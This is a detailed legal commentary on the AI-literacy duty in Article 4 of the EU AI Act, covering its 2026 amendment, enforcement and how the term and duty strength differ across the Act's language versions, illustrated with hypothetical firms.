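# How "AI literacy" in Article 4 of the EU AI Act was rendered across languages

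## What Article 4 asks of providers and deployers

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, calls it the first comprehensive legal framework for AI worldwide. The Act regulates AI according to risk. It bans nine practices, places heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applications, and imposes few requirements on most other systems.

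Article 4 applies at all of those levels. It obliges organisations that build or use AI systems to act on the "AI literacy" of the people who work with those systems, whether the system scores loan applicants or edits e-mails. The EU publishes its laws in 24 official languages, and English "literacy" has no single equivalent in the others, so the article reads differently across language versions. The English text also changed on 27 July 2026, when a softer wording replaced the one that had applied since 2 February 2025.

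### The original text

The original Article 4 was a single sentence, which the European Commission's *Article 4* reproduces in full. Providers and deployers had to "take measures to ensure" that their staff and certain other people had "a sufficient level of AI literacy", and they had to do so "to their best extent".

Article 3 of the Act, reprinted in its current form in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Neither definition has a minimum size. Marc Clemens, the founder of a platform for freelancers, points out in *EU AI Act Article 4* (2026) that a freelancer who drafts client proposals with a chatbot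 is a deployer, just as a bank is. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses their system's output in the EU.

The duty covers staff and "other persons dealing with the operation and use of AI systems" on the organisation's behalf. The European Commission reads the second group broadly. Its *AI Literacy*, a set of non-binding questions and answers from May 2025 (the Commission Q&A), lists a contractor, a service provider and a client as examples. The law firm Travers Smith, in *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement*, found the inclusion of clients surprising, and it is hard to disagree, because a client does not normally operate a system on the supplier's behalf.

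An organisation must also take into account these people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they will use the system, and the persons on whom they will use it. Because of the last factor, what a clerk needs to know about a scoring tool depends partly on whom it scores.

The required standard is difficult to interpret because the Act does not define a "sufficient level". The natural reading ties it to the factors just listed, so the level must be sufficient for the particular person, system and setting. "To their best extent" is not idiomatic English, but it clearly qualifies "ensure". Lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, a duty to reach an outcome, from an obligation of means, a duty to take suitable steps. The original sentence has elements of both, since "ensure" and "sufficient level" suggest a result, while "take measures" and "to their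 best extent" suggest means. On balance it reads as a demanding obligation of means, so an organisation that had done everything it could would have complied even if one employee had learned very little.

The Commission's plain-language summary of the article leaves out that qualifier, and so does the first answer in the Q&A. Both therefore describe a stricter duty than the one in the law.

### What "AI literacy" means in the Act

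Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow people "to make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to become aware of AI's opportunities and risks and the harm it can cause. The 2026 reform did not change this definition.

The definition covers providers, deployers and "affected persons", such as a job applicant ranked by software. Under either version of the text, Article 4 provides nothing for affected persons, so it does not require an employer to teach the applicant how the ranking works. The definition also fits such people awkwardly, since an applicant deploys nothing. In its Q&A, the Commission says Article 4 protects them indirectly, through better-informed staff.

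Recital 20 partly explains what AI literacy covers, describing it as the "necessary notions" for making informed decisions. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble, give reasons and guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. The notions may vary with the setting. They can include how to apply a system's technical elements correctly for people who develop it, how to interpret its output for people who use it, and how decisions made with AI's help will affect them for affected persons. The recital leaves promoting awareness among the wider public to public bodies. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of Member States' representatives, should support the Commission in this work, and the Commission and the Member States should encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

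### How the text changed in 2026

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*. According to a summary by the compliance vendor SAIG, the proposal would have removed the Article 4 duty from organisations and instead given the Member States and the Commission the task of promoting AI literacy.

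Parliament did not accept this. On 26 March 2026 it voted by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a position that would keep a duty on companies and also have public bodies support literacy in "the wider population". Parliament's English summary of the vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, puts this under the heading "Mastering AI", which looks like a translation back from the French term. Parliament and the Council, which represents the Member States' governments, reached a provisional deal on 7 May. The text was formally adopted in June, published on 24 July, and entered into force three days later.

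The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaces Article 4 with three paragraphs. The first keeps the duty on providers and deployers, the second requires the Commission and the Member States to help them, and the third requires the Board to issue recommendations.

| | Original Article 4 | Amended Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What organisations must do | "take measures to ensure" | "take measures to support the development of" |
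| Effort | "to their best extent" | No wording on effort |
| Level | "a sufficient level of AI literacy" | No duty to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" |
| Whose literacy | Staff and others acting on the organisation's behalf | The same |
| What to take into account | Knowledge, experience, education, training, context, persons on whom the system is used | The same |
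| Commission and Member States | No task in this article | Must "support and facilitate" organisations' efforts, especially those of small and medium-sized enterprises; the Commission must publish practical examples |
| The Board | No task in this article | Must adopt recommendations, including common objectives |

Recital 8 of the amending regulation gives the reasons for the change. Stakeholders had reported that "stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy" did not suit every kind of organisation, and data pointed to an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The recital, too, leaves out "to their best extent", so the lawmakers justified the change by describing a stricter rule than the one they were replacing. The three paragraphs do not mention the wider population, which Parliament had wanted to include.

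How much the amendment changed is debatable. The old text already imposed largely a duty of means, so the common description that Clemens reports, of a duty of results becoming a duty of means, overstates the change. Under the new wording, an authority can ask only what the organisation did and whether those measures suited the people and systems concerned. It can no longer ask whether staff reached a sufficient level of literacy and, if they did not, whether the organisation could have done more. The think tank Interface reads the amendment in much this way in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), which places "organisational measures at the centre" of the duty.

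The loss of "to their best extent" also matters, because the phrase required a best effort, even though it excused an organisation that had tried and failed. "Support" does not specify a level of effort, so a modest measure that fits the circumstances now seems to be enough. Under the old text, an organisation could be asked why it had not done more.

### What counts as compliance

The Commission's Q&A is the main day-to-day guide to the duty, though it does not bind courts. The Commission updated it on 27 July 2026, the day the new text took effect. Clemens quotes the updated version, whose answers on certificates, ChatGPT and penalties are identical to those of May 2025.

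The 2025 Q&A sets out four steps as a minimum. An organisation should give its people a general understanding of AI, including which systems it uses and what their dangers are. It should consider whether it develops AI systems or only uses other people's. It should also consider the risks of those systems and what staff need to know to handle them. It should then base its measures on that analysis, taking into account differences in what people already know, the sector, and the purpose the systems are used for.

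Beyond that, the European Commission requires very little. Organisations do not need a certificate, and an internal record of training or other guidance is enough. The Commission sets no fixed course and no special rules for banks or hospitals, and it does not require organisations to appoint an AI officer. Employers do not have to measure what their employees know, which was always slightly at odds with the earlier duty to ensure a "sufficient level" but is consistent with the new text. People with a degree or experience in AI development normally count as literate already, though the organisation should still ask whether they know its own systems and the legal and ethical issues.

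Two answers are firmer. Asking staff to read a system's instructions for use "might be ineffective and insufficient" in many cases, and high-risk systems may call for additional measures, in part because Article 26 separately requires deployers of such systems to have sufficiently trained people overseeing them. The 2026 reform postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest, so for now only Article 4 applies.

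### Supervision and penalties

The national market surveillance authorities that police product rules in each Member State also enforce Article 4; the AI Office, the Commission's own AI unit, does not. The authorities began supervising Article 4 on 2 August 2026 (one answer in the Q&A gives 3 August). The original wording lapsed under the amendment six days before supervision started, so on the Commission's timetable no authority ever enforced the "sufficient level" requirement while it was law.

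Article 99 of the Act sets the EU-wide fines, and none of them is for breaching Article 4. The highest tier, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, is for the prohibited practices. The next, up to €15 million or 3%, is for a closed list of other provisions. *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, summarises that list for companies as the duties attached to high-risk systems and the specific transparency duties. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* also points out that Article 4 is in neither tier, to correct the habit of quoting the €35 million figure in connection with staff training.

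The duty can still carry sanctions. Article 99(1) leaves it to the Member States to set penalties for infringements of the Act by operators, which include providers and deployers. A reworded version of that paragraph in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, apparently drafted for the Omnibus, expressly adds administrative fines to the possible measures and covers "any infringement". Under either wording, national law determines whether neglecting AI literacy carries a penalty and how large it is. According to the Q&A, any sanction must be proportionate and is more likely where poor training or guidance has led to an incident.

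Someone who suffers harm may bring a separate private claim under national law, but the AI Act creates no right to compensation.

### One firm under both texts

In a hypothetical eight-person firm that sells garden furniture, three employees use a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters to customers, and a freelancer does the same at busy times. The firm is the deployer, and the company that markets the chatbot is the provider. Article 4 covers all four people who use the chatbot, with the freelancer among the "other persons". *EU AI Act Update* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, gives freelancers as an example of people who act on an organisation's behalf. The Q&A covers almost the same case, a company whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate, and says the staff should know about specific risks such as hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to produce false statements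 that sound right.

The firm does not need to do much. Interface would put occasional users in its lowest tier, general awareness. Once the chatbot becomes integral to their job, they would move up a tier and should also learn to verify its output. Doing nothing would breach both versions of the law, but a reasonable response to either would be an hour's session built around two bad draft letters, a page of rules (check every price and promise, keep customers' personal data out of the chatbot) and a dated record of who attended.

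The original and amended versions of Article 4 have different consequences when training fails. Suppose an employee attends a session, learns little, and sends a letter promising a five-year guarantee that the chatbot invented. Under the original text, an authority could have asked whether her literacy was "sufficient", and the letter would have been evidence that it was not. The firm would then have had to show that it had done its best, and the lack of a follow-up might have counted against it. Under the amended text, her mistake alone proves nothing, and the authority has to ask whether the session suited people with her background doing that job.

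Suppose instead that the firm had only e-mailed its staff the chatbot's user guide. Under the old wording, that would very probably not have been enough. The firm has a better argument under the new wording, since sending a guide does support the development of literacy in a minimal sense. The argument is still weak, because the firm must take account of what its staff already know, and it does not do so by just forwarding a guide.

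In both cases, any claim the customer has over the guarantee rests on national law, where the firm's training record may still matter. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, warns in *AI literacy* that a lack of literacy can breach the duty of care, particularly when it causes harm.

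## The official words for "AI literacy" in the EU's languages

Most organisations in the EU read Article 4 in a language other than English. For "AI literacy", the Spanish version uses *alfabetización*, a word for teaching people to read and write, while the German uses *Kompetenz* (competence) and the French uses *maîtrise* (mastery).

The register of the Council of the EU holds both laws in separate language versions, dated 14 May 2024 for the AI Act and 18 June 2026 for the Digital Omnibus on AI. These versions are a few weeks older than the signed laws, and small corrections were still possible. For example, recital 2 of the Polish Omnibus has "opóźnione przygotowanie" ("delayed preparation") of technical standards in the Council's first text and "opóźnienia w przygotowaniu" ("delays in the preparation") in its revised text. Corrections this small are unlikely to have changed a defined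 term.

| Language | Term | Literal gloss | Idea | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | AI literacy | | Reading and writing | Title of Article 4 |
| Spanish | Alfabetización en materia de IA | "Teaching to read and write, in the matter of AI" | Reading and writing | Title of amended Article 4 |
| Italian | Alfabetizzazione in materia di IA | The same as the Spanish | Reading and writing | Title of Article 4, 2024 and 2026 |
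| German | KI-Kompetenz | "AI competence" | Competence | Recital 8 of the Omnibus |
| Danish | AI-færdigheder | "AI skills" | Skills | Title of amended Article 4 |
| French | Maîtrise de l'IA | "Mastery of AI" | Mastery | Title of Article 4, 2024 and 2026 |

Eighteen official languages are missing from the table: Bulgarian, Croatian, Czech, Dutch, Estonian, Finnish, Greek, Hungarian, Irish, Latvian, Lithuanian, Maltese, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Slovak, Slovene and Swedish. The six languages in the table are all Germanic or Romance, and the Slavic, Baltic and Finno-Ugric versions may well be based on different ideas.

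### Reading and writing

The English word "literacy" refers to a state that a person either has or lacks. English speakers have long applied it to more than reading and writing, as in "computer literacy" or "financial literacy", where it means a basic working understanding of a subject.

The Spanish and Italian words come from the verbs *alfabetizar* and *alfabetizzare*, which mean to teach someone to read and write. The nouns refer to the teaching but can also mean its result, as "education" can in English. In both languages' terms for a literacy campaign, they refer to the teaching.

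This makes the grammar of Article 4 slightly ambiguous. The Council of the EU's Spanish text of the amended article requires organisations to support the development of "la alfabetización en materia de IA de su personal" ("the AI literacy of their staff"). The Spanish phrase can refer to what the staff know or to teaching them, while the English phrase can refer only to what they know.

The original Article 4 made it clearer that "alfabetizzazione" meant a result rather than teaching. In the European Parliament and Council's *Regolamento sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), the Italian text of the Act, providers and deployers had to ensure "un livello sufficiente di alfabetizzazione" ("a sufficient level of literacy"), and only a result can have a level. The Council of the EU's Italian text of 2026 instead has "lo sviluppo dell'alfabetizzazione" ("the development of literacy"). This probably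 still refers to a result, since the next sentence again uses "livello" and the definition lists things that a person has, but an Italian reader could take it to mean more and better teaching. Someone who saw only the article's title could also reasonably expect it to be about training courses.

Both words also suggest beginners. That suits recital 20, where the goal is only to provide the "necessary notions", but it is an odd fit for the engineers who build AI systems, whom Article 4 also covers. The usual Dutch term, *AI-geletterdheid*, is closer to the English. It comes from *geletterd* ("lettered") and refers to a state.

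### Competence and skills

In everyday German, *Kompetenz* means the ability to deal well with a subject, and the word is common in job advertisements and school curricula. It has no connection with letters or beginners. It can also mean the formal powers of an office or authority, but nobody would read *KI-Kompetenz* that way. The German counterpart to the Spanish and Italian words is *Alphabetisierung*, which speakers mostly use for actual reading and writing.

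The choice of *Kompetenz* also affects how the amended law reads, because the Board must take "European competence frameworks" into account in its recommendations. English uses separate words, "competence" and "literacy", so a reader has to work out how they relate. Spanish also uses separate words, with "marcos europeos de competencias" ("European competence frameworks") next to *alfabetización*, as does Danish, with *kompetencerammer* ("competence frameworks") next to *AI-færdigheder*.

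German uses the same word, *Kompetenz*, for "literacy" in "AI literacy" and for "competence". Recital 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026) gives two examples of a *Kompetenzrahmen*, or competence framework: DigComp, the EU's framework of digital competences for citizens, and the "KI-Kompetenzrahmen", a framework on AI for primary and secondary schools. The French name of the school framework also shares a term with Article 4, *maîtrise de l'IA*, but only the German wording links Article 4 to competence frameworks in general. A German personnel department can therefore group *KI-Kompetenz* with the other competences it already manages, and the wording of the law encourages this.

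Danish *færdigheder* is plural and means skills, usually practical ones. It is the narrowest rendering in the table, because the definition in Article 3(56) covers "skills, knowledge and understanding" and the Danish term names the whole after the first of these. The word fits being able to write a good prompt better than it fits knowing that a recruitment tool may discriminate, which most people would not call a skill.

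*Vejledning om AI-færdigheder* ("Guidance on AI skills"), from Denmark's digital government agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, says in its opening lines that the term is "oversat fra AI-literacy" ("translated from AI literacy") and that organisations should equip their staff with "tilstrækkelig og relevant viden" ("sufficient and relevant knowledge"). Danish readers can therefore see that the "skills" in the title consist largely of knowledge.

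Swedish may combine knowledge and skill in one word. The European Commission used *AI-kunnighet* in the Swedish text of its 2025 proposal to amend the Act. The noun comes from *kunnig*, which can mean "knowledgeable" or "skilled", and it names a state, as "literacy" does. The proposal does not establish which term the Swedish title of Article 4 uses.

### Mastery

*Maîtrise* implies the most skill of any word in the table. French speakers use it for a good command of a language, an instrument or a technique. Mastering a subject means having little left to learn about it, which is more than the ability to follow it that literacy implies. "Mastery" also goes well beyond the "necessary notions" of recital 20.

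However, *maîtrise* is more flexible than the English "mastery" and can suggest full command without requiring it. People can have a partial *maîtrise* of a language, and the original article required only "un niveau suffisant de maîtrise" ("a sufficient level of mastery"), which would make little sense if the word always meant full command.

*Maîtrise* also means control, as in *maîtrise des risques* ("risk control") or *maîtrise de soi* ("self-control"). Out of context, *maîtrise de l'IA* could mean keeping AI under control, a plausible title for an article in a law about the dangers of AI. The definition in Article 3 rules this out because it concerns what people know and can do, but someone who hasn't read it might misunderstand the term.

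The French preposition after the term changed in 2026. The Council of the EU's French text of the original article refers to a sufficient level of mastery "pour leur personnel" ("for their staff"). The European Parliament and Council's *Train de mesures omnibus numérique sur l'IA* (2026) requires organisations to encourage the development of mastery "par leur personnel" ("by their staff"). The change makes mastery sound like something employees achieve rather than something their employer supplies. Both English versions use "of their staff".

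### Where the terms came from

Neither law explains the choice of term in any language, and the translators' reasons appear to be undocumented. Older vocabulary offers some clues.

"Media literacy" has been part of EU law for years, and the Audiovisual Media Services Directive obliges Member States to promote it. The established German word for it is *Medienkompetenz*, and the usual Spanish and Italian terms are *alfabetización mediática* and *alfabetizzazione mediatica*. Replacing media with AI in each gives more or less the term in the Act. The German translators did not need to decide whether literacy is a kind of competence, because German speakers had long used *Kompetenz* for media literacy.

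French is the exception. Its usual term for media literacy is *éducation aux médias* ("media education"), which refers to something schools and teachers do. If Article 4 had followed that model, it would have been about *éducation à l'IA*, and the definition would have had to describe education as a set of skills. *Alphabétisation*, the French relative of the Spanish and Italian words, mostly suggests classes for adults who cannot read. *Littératie* is closer to the English, but it is more common in Quebec and in international surveys of education than in ordinary French.

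*Compétence* would have been the obvious remaining choice in French, but the translators may have avoided it because they had already used *compétences* for "skills" in the definition. *Compétence en IA* would then have been defined as competences, knowledge and understanding. The Italian translators, who used *competenze* for "skills", would have had the same problem. German can avoid it by using *Fähigkeiten* ("abilities") for "skills", as in recital 8 of the Omnibus. This is a guess, but it would explain why *Kompetenz* was an easier choice in German than the equivalent words were in French and Italian.

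The Data Act, the EU's 2023 law on access to data, is the closest precedent for the definition. One of its recitals describes "data literacy" with the same three nouns. The AI Act's drafters therefore had wording they could reuse, and its translators had a recent text in their own languages to consult.

### "Informed deployment" in the definition

The English phrase "make an informed deployment" is awkward, and the translators rendered it differently. Their words for "deployer" also matter, because English readers can use "deployer" to understand "deployment" and vice versa.

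| Language | "Deployer" | Literal gloss | "Deployment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | *déployeur* | "deployer" | *déploiement* ("deployment") |
| Spanish | *responsable del despliegue* | "person responsible for the deployment" | *despliegue* ("deployment") |
| Italian | *deployer* | The English word | *diffusione* ("spread", "dissemination") |
| German | *Betreiber* | "operator" | *Einsatz* ("use") |

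Italian departs furthest from the English. The translators kept "deployer" as a foreign word but translated "deployment" as *diffusione*, so an Italian reader cannot see that the two terms are related. The definition refers to the ability to carry out "una diffusione informata dei sistemi di IA" ("an informed dissemination of AI systems"). "Dissemination" does not describe using a system, as a bank clerk does when checking a loan applicant's score.

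The Italian text also uses *diffusione* for deployment elsewhere. In recital 12, a system may go on adapting "dopo la diffusione" ("after deployment"), and Article 7 refers to the benefits of a system's *diffusione*. Recital 1, though, says the Act aims to promote the *diffusione* of trustworthy AI. Where the Omnibus restates that aim, the French text has *adoption* and the German has *Einführung* ("introduction"). The Italian text thus uses one word both for the spread of AI through the economy and for one firm's decision to use a system. The broader sense is confusing in a definition that is supposed to tell employees what they should be able to do. The Italian recital 13 is much clearer, since it describes a deployer simply as someone who "utilizza" ("uses") an AI system.

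The French translators kept *déploiement* but translated "informed" with the idiom "en toute connaissance de cause" ("in full knowledge of the facts"). Elsewhere in the Act they used a plainer word, translating "informed decision" as "décision éclairée" and "informed consent" as "consentement éclairé". The Italian version uses *informata* or *informato* in all three places. Together with *maîtrise*, the idiom makes the French definition sound more demanding than the English one, although both list the same things that people need.

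German has the plainest wording of the four. In recital 8 of the Omnibus, AI literacy equips people to take "fundierte Entscheidungen über den Einsatz von KI-Systemen" ("well-founded decisions about the use of AI systems"). *Einsatz* applies equally well to an employee opening a chatbot and a company installing new software, and for most deployers, deployment just means use. *Betreiber*, the German for "deployer", fits less well because it usually refers to whoever runs a plant, a network or a website, and a freelancer with a chatbot subscription may not realise it applies to her.

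The Spanish term has a similar drawback. A *responsable del despliegue* sounds like the manager in charge of a roll-out, although the term also covers freelancers. The Danish *idriftsætter* ("one who puts into operation") also suggests starting a system more than using it daily. Swedish readers could mistake one role for the other, because the Commission's proposal calls providers and deployers *leverantörer och tillhandahållare*, which literally means something close to "suppliers and providers".

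Several versions also blur the distinction English makes between the definition's "affected persons" and "data subjects", the people whose personal data an organisation processes. The French *personnes concernées* and the German *betroffene Personen*, which appears in recital 8 of the Omnibus, are also the terms for "data subjects" in EU data-protection law. The Italian *persone interessate* is nearly identical to the data-protection term, *interessati*. A job applicant ranked by software is usually both an affected person and a data subject, so the overlap rarely does harm, but it could lead a data-protection officer to assume that the two groups are always the same.

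Other differences in the definition are slight. The French version translates "harm" as *préjudices*. Elsewhere in the Act, it uses that word mainly for injury to people and *dommage* for damage to property. The Italian version uses *danni* for both.

### The same terms after 2026

The 2026 reform rewrote Article 4 without replacing the term in its title. The French and Italian titles are the same in both laws. In German, recital 8 of the Omnibus uses *KI-Kompetenz* for both the old duty and the new one. The Danish agency's guidance on the original article and the Council of the EU's Danish text of the amended one both use *AI-færdigheder*.

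The lawmakers had little choice but to keep the existing words for "AI literacy", because changing them in Article 4 alone would have broken the link between the duty and the unchanged definition. Less central terms were less stable. For example, the Board is a *comitato* ("committee") in the Italian text of May 2024 but a *consiglio* ("council") in the June 2026 text.

The Commission's translated web pages in Spanish and Italian use different words for "deployer" from those in the Act, which has *responsable del despliegue* in Spanish and *deployer* in Italian. A small firm that searches the regulation for the website's term may therefore not find the duties that apply to it. The pages also call the Act the *Ley de IA* and the *legge sull'IA* ("AI law"), although the official titles have *Reglamento* and *regolamento* ("regulation"), but readers will still know which law the Commission means.

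## How strong the duty sounds in each language, and which version counts

Article 4 sets how hard an organisation must work to give its staff AI literacy. The wording of this duty varies between language versions, as does the term "AI literacy" itself.

### Doing one's best and doing what is possible

In the original Article 4, the strength of the duty depended on a verb and a qualifier.

| Language | Verb | Qualifier | Literal gloss of the qualifier |
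|---|---|---|---|
| English | ensure | to their best extent | |
| German | *sicherstellen* | *nach besten Kräften* | "to the best of their powers" |
| French | *garantir* | *dans toute la mesure du possible* | "to the full extent of the possible" |
| Spanish | *garantizar* | *en la mayor medida posible* | "to the greatest extent possible" |
| Italian | *garantire* | *nella misura del possibile* | "to the extent of the possible" |

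The English and German qualifiers are about effort, while the French, Spanish and Italian ones are about what is possible. French *toute* ("all") and Spanish *mayor* ("greatest") set the standard at the limit of what is possible. Italian has no such word, and people use *nella misura del possibile* ("as far as possible") in everyday promises, such as to answer letters. To an ordinary reader, it is the mildest of the five.

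Read literally, though, the Italian text could be stricter than the German. The German wording limits the duty to a firm's powers, which are smaller for a firm of eight people than for a bank, while the Italian limits it to what is possible, which need not depend on who is acting. Under the Italian text, an inspector might therefore require a small firm to hire a specialist trainer for a week even if the bill wiped out its profit for the quarter, but not under the German.

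A court would be unlikely to accept this. Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, and the article itself required organisations to consider their staff's background and the setting in which they would use the system. Both phrases then require roughly the same thing, the suitable measures that an organisation of that kind can reasonably take. The UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international contracts, have no authority over the AI Act, but they similarly define a duty of "best efforts" as the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances.

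In the other four versions, the qualifier applies to the act of ensuring, but the Spanish word order allows another reading. The Spanish text required measures to ensure "que, en la mayor medida posible, su personal" ("that, to the greatest extent possible, their staff") had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The qualifier can also apply to the result here, so the aim could be read as getting as many employees as possible to that level.

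### Means and result

EU translators routinely use the three Romance verbs to mean "ensure", but these are also the everyday verbs for "guarantee", which makes the duty sound more like an obligation of result.

The distinction between obligations of means and of result comes from French private law, where the jurist René Demogue set it out in the 1920s. A carrier owes a result, so if the parcel does not arrive, the carrier is in breach unless it can prove an excuse such as a natural disaster. A surgeon normally owes only means, so a patient who does not recover must show that the surgeon was careless. In practice the difference is largely about proof. Under an obligation of means, an authority that finds an employee without sufficient AI literacy must also show that the employer's measures fell short.

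*Garantir* alone would suggest a duty to achieve a result, but *dans toute la mesure du possible* makes it a duty of means. The qualifiers in the other four languages limit their verbs in the same way, so all five original versions impose the same kind of duty despite their differences in tone.

Quoting the verb without the qualifier changes the category. The Spanish law firm ECIJA (2026) does this when it describes the old rule as requiring that organisations "garanticen" ("guarantee") a sufficient level. Recital 8 of the amending regulation omits the qualifier in English and in the other four languages.

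### "Support the development of"

The amended article has a weaker verb and no qualifier. Recital 8 also describes the new duty, and in some languages it uses different words.

| Language | Amended Article 4 | Recital 8 |
|---|---|---|
| English | support the development of | support the development of |
| German | *die Entwicklung … unterstützen* ("support the development") | *fördern* ("promote", "advance") |
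| French | *favoriser le développement* ("encourage the development") | *soutenir le développement* ("support the development") |
| Spanish | *apoyar el desarrollo* ("support the development") | *apoyar el desarrollo* |
| Italian | *sostenere lo sviluppo* ("support the development") | *a sostegno dello sviluppo* ("in support of the development") |

The European Parliament and Council's German text uses *unterstützen* in the article and *fördern* in the recital. *Unterstützen* means to help with something that is already under way or that somebody else is doing. *Fördern* is more active, and is the usual verb for a government subsidising an industry. In the recital, its direct object is *KI-Kompetenz*, so employers are to promote competence itself and not just support its development. An employer who merely lets staff attend a free course during working hours is supporting their development,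 but that would be hard to describe as *fördern*.

In English, Recital 8, as reprinted in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, repeats the article's phrase word for word, so there is no such shift. French shifts in a different way, between *favoriser*, which suggests creating good conditions, and *soutenir*, which suggests giving help.

The German variation looks like a matter of style. In the amended article, *fördern* also translates "facilitate" in paragraph 2, and the related noun *Förderung* translates "promotion" in paragraph 3, so one German root covers three English expressions. French does the reverse. Where English has "support" in all three paragraphs, the European Parliament and Council's French text uses *favoriser* for employers, *soutenir* for the Commission and the Member States, and *aider* ("help") for the Board. Building a legal argument on any of these choices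 would be risky.

ECIJA quotes the new duty in Spanish as "apoyar la promoción" ("support the promotion") of literacy, but the Council of the EU's Spanish text uses *desarrollo* ("development"). A company that relied on ECIJA's quotation might think it only had to promote literacy, for example with a poster campaign.

The last sentence of paragraph 1, which says that no individual level need be guaranteed, also reads slightly differently across languages. The French, Spanish and Italian versions use the same verbs as the original article (*garantir*, *garantizar* and *garantire*), so the lawmakers appear to be revoking the old duty by name. The English and German versions change the verb, from "ensure" to "guarantee" and from *sicherstellen* to *garantieren*. The English change does not support an argument that organisations must still ensure a level without guaranteeing it, because "ensure"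 no longer appears in the article.

The sentence also refers only to individuals, but the amended article sets no level for anyone, individually or collectively, so an authority would have no basis for insisting on a certain level across the workforce as a whole. The Spanish wording, "de ninguna persona en particular" ("of no person in particular"), leaves the most room for reading in such a requirement. So does a German learning platform's paraphrase in AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), which says organisations need not guarantee that "every individual" reaches a certain level. That could imply that most people still have to reach it.

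The duty is still binding. Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) call it a *compito* ("task") in an Italian commentary, but the Council of the EU's Italian text uses *obbligo* ("obligation"), and the other four versions use equivalents of *obbligo*.

### No version prevails

All the versions listed in EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, have the same status. EU law gives the English version no priority in settling doubts, even though the covers of the Council's German, French and Italian texts carry the note "OR. en", meaning that the original is in English.

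Regulation No 1 of 1958 requires the EU to draft its regulations in the official languages. In *CILFIT* (283/81, 1982), the Court of Justice held that the language versions of EU legislation "are all equally authentic" and that interpreting a provision therefore involves comparing them. The Court added that EU law has its own terminology, which need not match national legal concepts even where all the versions agree. Article 55 of the Treaty on European Union makes the Treaty's own language versions equally authentic too.

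In *Bouchereau* (30/77), the Court held that when language versions diverge, courts must look to "the purpose and general scheme of the rules". English magistrates were considering whether to recommend deporting a French worker convicted of a drug offence, and the Court had to decide whether such a recommendation was a "measure" under a directive. Almost every version used different terms in the two relevant articles, but the Court refused to draw any legal consequence from the terminology. The same reasoning applies to *fördern* and *unterstützen*.

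The Court does not always follow the strictest language version. In an earlier case, *Stauder* (29/69), the German text of a scheme for cheap butter required welfare recipients to present a voucher bearing their name, while other versions required only a voucher that could be linked to the recipient. The Court chose the more liberal reading because it was enough to achieve the scheme's aim.

In *Consorzio Italian Management* (C-561/19, 2021), the Court accepted that national courts of last instance need not examine all 24 language versions. They must still bear in mind the divergences they know of, especially those the parties have pointed out. No single version can be the sole basis for an interpretation or take priority over the others. An Italian firm therefore could not defend itself just by citing *nella misura del possibile*, although a court might take the firm's reliance on the Italian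 text into account when setting a penalty.

Courts do not yet seem to have ruled on Article 4, so the following case is hypothetical.

### An employee who does not learn

A home insurer's claims handlers use an AI system that suggests how much to pay for water damage. In autumn 2025 the insurer gives them two half-days of training, with exercises based on real files in which the suggestion was wrong. One handler passes the quiz and can explain why the system makes mistakes. Back at her desk, she approves whatever the system suggests, including paying nothing for a ceiling that photographs clearly show has collapsed.

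No authority was supervising Article 4 at the time. A court hearing the policyholder's claim for damages might still have to consider the original text, because it was the law when she made the decision. The court would first ask whether she had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, and the choice of noun seems to matter to that question.

Someone who understands how an AI system works and where it goes wrong, but fails to act on that knowledge, is still literate in the ordinary sense, just as a financially literate person can understand compound interest and still overspend. The German *Kompetenz* is harder to attribute to her because it includes being able to act on what she knows, and the French *maîtrise* is harder still. The Act's definition does not entirely remove the problem because it sets no level, so a judge has to decide what "sufficient" means alongside whichever noun that language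 version uses. "Sufficient mastery" sounds like a much higher standard than "sufficient literacy", which sounds like a minimum.

A court must apply the Act's definition of AI literacy, not the dictionary meaning of the term in each language. Article 3(56) lists skills as well as knowledge and understanding, so an English-speaking judge must consider more than what the handler knows. A French judge cannot demand more than the listed elements just because *maîtrise* sounds ambitious. All the language versions must have the same meaning, and where their nouns differ, the court must follow *Bouchereau* and look to the purpose and scheme of the Act.

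The phrase "necessary notions" in Recital 20 suggests a modest standard. So does Article 26, which separately requires "competence" of people overseeing high-risk systems. That requirement would add little if Article 4 already demanded full professional competence from everyone who uses any AI system.

The reply is the stronger argument. There is a small risk that national judges will be influenced, without noticing, by the noun in their own language's version, but they have no good legal reason to reach different results. The handler falls short under every language version, because approving a suggestion against the evidence in front of her is not informed use of the system.

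That does not settle the case, because the insurer only had to do its best, not guarantee a result. Its training was probably enough under all five versions if it had no reason to suspect a problem. But if it ignored routine checks that had flagged her decisions, it did not do its best under any of them.

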